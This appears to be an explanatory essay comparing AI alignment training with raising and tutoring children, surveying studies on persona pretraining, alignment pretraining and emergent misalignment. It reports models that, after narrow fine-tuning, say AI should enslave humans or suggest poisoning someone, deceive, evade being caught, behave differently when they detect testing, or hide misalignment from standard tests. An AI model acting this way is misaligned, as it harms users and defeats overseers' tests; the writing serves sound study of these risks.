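This reply relies on Byrnes's theory of the brain, which Asterisk's *The sweet lesson of neuroscience* describes. The theory divides the brain into a learning subsystem, which learns from experience, and a mostly hardwired steering subsystem, which sets the goals and rewards that guide the learning. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes traces much of human kindness to two of these rewards. The sympathy reward makes people feel good when a friend is happy. The approval reward makes them feel good when someone they like or admire thinks well of them, and it gradually develops into pride in being honest or helpful.

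Training on human ratings is somewhat like the approval reward because it strengthens whatever the raters like. Byrnes worries that wanting approval may keep people honest only while they might get caught, and that a very capable AI could learn to avoid getting caught. But he also notes that people can care how they would look to a cartoon character, who can't catch anyone. So he isn't sure whether an AI with an approval reward would stay honest.

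Viteri and Byrnes are partly discussing different kinds of system. Viteri means one that learns by predicting text, and accepts that programmers must build something in, but only by shaping how the system interacts with its surroundings. Byrnes allows that an AI trained to imitate many children might behave like a child. Language models learn in roughly this way, from text by people who had the drives Byrnes describes, so they can reproduce kind behavior without having those drives. A language model is therefore not much like a rock, but its kindness comes from the text it has read and did not require human companionship.

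Byrnes thinks upbringing matters, because people from very different cultures grow up with different ideas of a good life. He expects being raised by a loving family would probably be enough for an AI with the right drives, but doubts it is necessary or practical. Such an AI might learn mostly by watching people, for example in sped-up videos with labels showing who deserves admiration.

So neither view supports the claim that hours of personal attention are what a model lacks. If Viteri is right, developers should concentrate on the training data and procedure. If Byrnes is right, they first have to work out which drives to build in, and extra tutoring can't replace those drives.

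### Raising a model on rewritten text

Aydin and colleagues compare "model raising" to bringing up a child, but the model would have very little contact with people. They want to rewrite the training text as the experiences of a single "I". A copy of *Moby Dick* would begin with the narrator saying that he or she is reading it today. A lesson about kindness could come from a grandfather in a scripted conversation. The text would present simple definitions of honesty first, then historical cases of corruption, and finally hard dilemmas in journalism, medicine and law. It would include the chosen values alongside the skills from the first token. No group of people could rewrite that much text, so Aydin and colleagues would have existing language models do it.

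Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, including Aydin, tested part of this idea in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026). They had a language model add a short first-person comment to each of about 51 million documents, a tenth of the training set. Each comment considered the document in light of a written constitution. At one comment a minute, people would have needed about 857,000 hours to write them all. Instead, people mainly had to write the guidelines and help check the quality.

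The researchers then trained models with the comments throughout pretraining, only near the end, or not at all. The models trained with them from the start followed the constitution best. They also chose the risky option less often in moral dilemmas that the training had not targeted, and gave the highest priority to truthfulness and justice, while the other models favored learning and creativity. Adding the comments only near the end did not improve choices in the dilemmas. The advantage of starting early on those choices was about 4 percentage points for a model with 1.7 billion weights and 19 points for one with 3 billion weights, which also trained on five times as much text.

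The late comments worked at least as well as early ones at making the model resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick it into giving harmful answers. The benefits also depended on later training that connected the "I" in the comments to the assistant that users talk to.

Even the larger of these models is tiny compared with commercial chatbots. The researchers looked at which of two options the model assigned a higher probability in each dilemma, so the results show what a model would pick in a quiz, not how it would act over a long task. The researchers also didn't test whether ordering the text from simple to complex helps.

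A similar experiment suggests that an early start isn't essential. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion weights and added documents about AI systems that behaved well under pressure. Other models wrote these documents, which made up about 1 percent of the text. When the trained models had to choose between a good and a bad action in thousands of invented situations, the added documents cut the share of bad choices from 45 to 9 percent. Adding them only in the last tenth of training gave most of the benefit.

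The studies may disagree because Tice and colleagues' documents described AI systems in situations much like those in the test, while the comments in the other study were about ordinary web pages. Lessons that resemble the test may take less time to learn. Neither study compared text with human attention, which might have worked even better. But both studies used hardly any human time per document and still produced large changes in how models answer moral questions.

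Tice and colleagues also trained one group of models on extra documents about AI systems behaving badly. After the same later training, these models made fewer bad choices than models trained on only the usual amount of text about AI. Research on children would not have led us to expect this result. The researchers suggest that later training may remove a behavior more easily when the model has already learned it clearly.

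### When a narrow lesson spreads

A model can apply a lesson far too widely, whereas teachers usually worry that children will not apply one widely enough. In 2025 Jan Betley of the nonprofit Truthful AI and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each paired with code that contained a security flaw, with no indication that the code was insecure. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025), the model then wrote that AI should enslave humans. When the researchers wrote that they were fed up with a husband, it suggested baking him muffins with antifreeze.

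The model gave answers like these 20 percent of the time on a selected set of questions and 5.9 percent of the time on a larger set, while the original GPT-4o almost never did. The model still refused to give a recipe for napalm, so a test of whether it refused dangerous requests could have missed the problem. Betley and colleagues named the effect emergent misalignment. Science Media Centre Spain's *Study warns that misaligned AI models can spread harmful behaviours* (2026) reports that *Nature* published their study in January 2026, and that by then they had found rates of up to about 50 percent in newer models.

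Other kinds of bad training have the same effect. After researchers at Imperial College London trained models on small sets of bad advice on subjects such as medicine and finance, the models gave malicious answers 40 percent of the time. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, repeated the result at OpenAI with wrong answers on subjects from law to car maintenance. Subtle mistakes caused slightly more misalignment than obvious ones. Models also became broadly misaligned without seeing any examples, when reinforcement learning rewarded their wrong answers with only a score.

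One result is mildly reassuring for anyone who wants to rely on human teachers. In most of these experiments, language models wrote the bad advice. When Wang and colleagues used natural data from people instead, broad misalignment appeared only if the original model was already slightly misaligned or the training had made it slightly incoherent.

No study of tutoring or mentoring has found anything similar in children. A pupil with a careless woodwork teacher may learn to build chairs badly, but nobody expects the pupil to start giving people dangerous advice as a result.

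Researchers disagree about why it happens in models. Wang and colleagues think that a model learns to imitate many characters during pretraining, and that training on bad answers strengthens a malicious one. They looked for patterns of activity inside the model that had grown stronger after this training and found one that seemed to represent a toxic character. Boosting this pattern made ordinary GPT-4o misaligned, and suppressing it made the misaligned versions behave better. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, did the same with open models and got misalignment rates of up to 62 percent by boosting a single pattern. When they searched a million web documents for text that matched such patterns, they found stories about villains and domination.

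*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) proposes another explanation, that the bad training erodes the good behavior a model learned earlier. This can't fully explain the effect, because Wang and colleagues also found it in a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute the idea of a malicious character. They compared the original model's internal activity on a new question with its activity on the training examples. The more similar the activity, the worse the model's answer to that question after training, with an average correlation of −0.73. The correlation for single questions is probably weaker, because they averaged the answers over groups of up to 20 questions and reported the part of each network that gave the best fit. Changing the format of the training examples but not their content, by rewriting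 bad medical advice as computer code or insecure code as advice, cut the rate of misaligned answers by about half on average.

The explanations may be compatible, since calling up the same character could be what makes a question close to the training examples. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) leaves the question open, partly because each explanation relies on different models and data. The researchers tested eight models with 13 sets of training data and found that models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment could misbehave in very different ways. For example, one might deceive more often while another gave more dangerous advice.

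Pupils whose tutor is consistently wrong about fractions will learn the same mistakes about fractions. But when human teachers are consistently wrong about one kind of case, a model may change in ways that none of them would think to check, so people who teach a model one subject need to test it on many others.

Good lessons can also generalize. Anthropic found that training Claude on examples of thoughtful advice improved its behavior in very different situations. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* suggests the same.

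A 2026 paper describes training models on short replies in which an ordinary person tells a counselor about an immediate reaction to an everyday event. Each of six beliefs had 343 replies, and training on them could shift a model toward the belief behind the reactions. GPT-4o wrote the replies, but people could write and revise a few hundred short examples by hand.

### What later training erases

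A lesson that a model learns quickly can also disappear quickly. Wang and colleagues needed only 200 good examples to remove the misalignment caused by training on insecure code. Good lessons can be fragile too. Domingues and colleagues cite several studies in which a little further training, sometimes on harmless data, made models less likely to refuse harmful requests. Sara Hooker, who leads a research lab at the AI company Cohere, told Quanta Magazine that if people can keep training a model after its release, nothing stops them from undoing a lot of its alignment.

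The learner with a single weight is the extreme case of forgetting. Suppose 44 training steps have brought the weight close to 2, and a later teacher wants it to be 0. Another 44 steps with the same input will bring it down to about 0.02, erasing almost all of the first lesson. A model with billions of weights can keep an old lesson in weights that the new training hardly changes. But gradient descent reduces only the error on the examples used in training, so it does nothing to protect the old lesson unless the new training includes examples of it.

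Unlike fadeout in children, forgetting in a model happens only when somebody trains it again. The developer can save a copy of the model, mix old examples into new training, and repeat the same tests after every stage. So forgetting is probably easier to manage in models than in children, if the developer has a good test of what the model might forget.

Lessons from pretraining seem to last longer. Tice and colleagues put all their models through the same later training, which included safety examples. Afterwards, when prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the models pretrained on text about well-behaved AI made bad choices 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for models pretrained on ordinary text.

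People can correct a model's own attempts only late in training, once it can produce attempts worth correcting. The lessons that seem to last longest come earlier, when the model is reading far more text than people could ever comment on. This is a problem for training that relies on intensive human labor. People could still shape the earlier stage by deciding what the text should convey, but this is closer to writing a textbook than to tutoring.

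### Cautions that still apply

Three warnings from the human trials still apply when the learner is a model. Effects may shrink as a program grows, results look better on the trainer's own tests, and lessons may not carry over to new settings.

Tutoring programs had smaller effects as they grew, and some of the reasons would apply to a company that hired thousands of people to teach a model. A small project can choose its teachers carefully and supervise them closely, as OpenAI did with the 40 contractors for InstructGPT. With 30,000 people, the quality of the teaching would vary more and disagreements would be harder to settle.

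Tutoring has no parallel to making the learner larger. The benefit of early comments grew when Minder and colleagues used a larger model and more text. Training on insecure code also did more harm to GPT-4o than to the smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo. A trial on a small model could therefore underestimate the benefits or the side effects of a teaching method.

Tests that resemble the training can exaggerate its effects on models, just as researcher-made tests do in tutoring. When Tice and colleagues added documents about AI behaving badly, the share of bad choices rose from 45 to 51 percent on questions that had matching documents but stayed at 40 percent on questions that didn't. Testing only the matched questions would have hidden this difference. The effect of documents about good behavior did extend to the unmatched questions, where bad choices fell from 40 to 6 percent. The same insecure-code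 model could also have a misalignment rate of either 20 or 5.9 percent, depending on the questions.

Weak carry-over is still a concern despite emergent misalignment, because a model can generalize too widely in one direction and too little in another. Late comments made Minder and colleagues' models better at resisting jailbreaks but didn't improve their choices in moral dilemmas. A model may also behave differently when it detects signs of training or testing. Domingues and colleagues describe attempts to cure emergent misalignment that only hid it. The treated models passed the standard tests but misbehaved again when a prompt contained cues from the original bad training.
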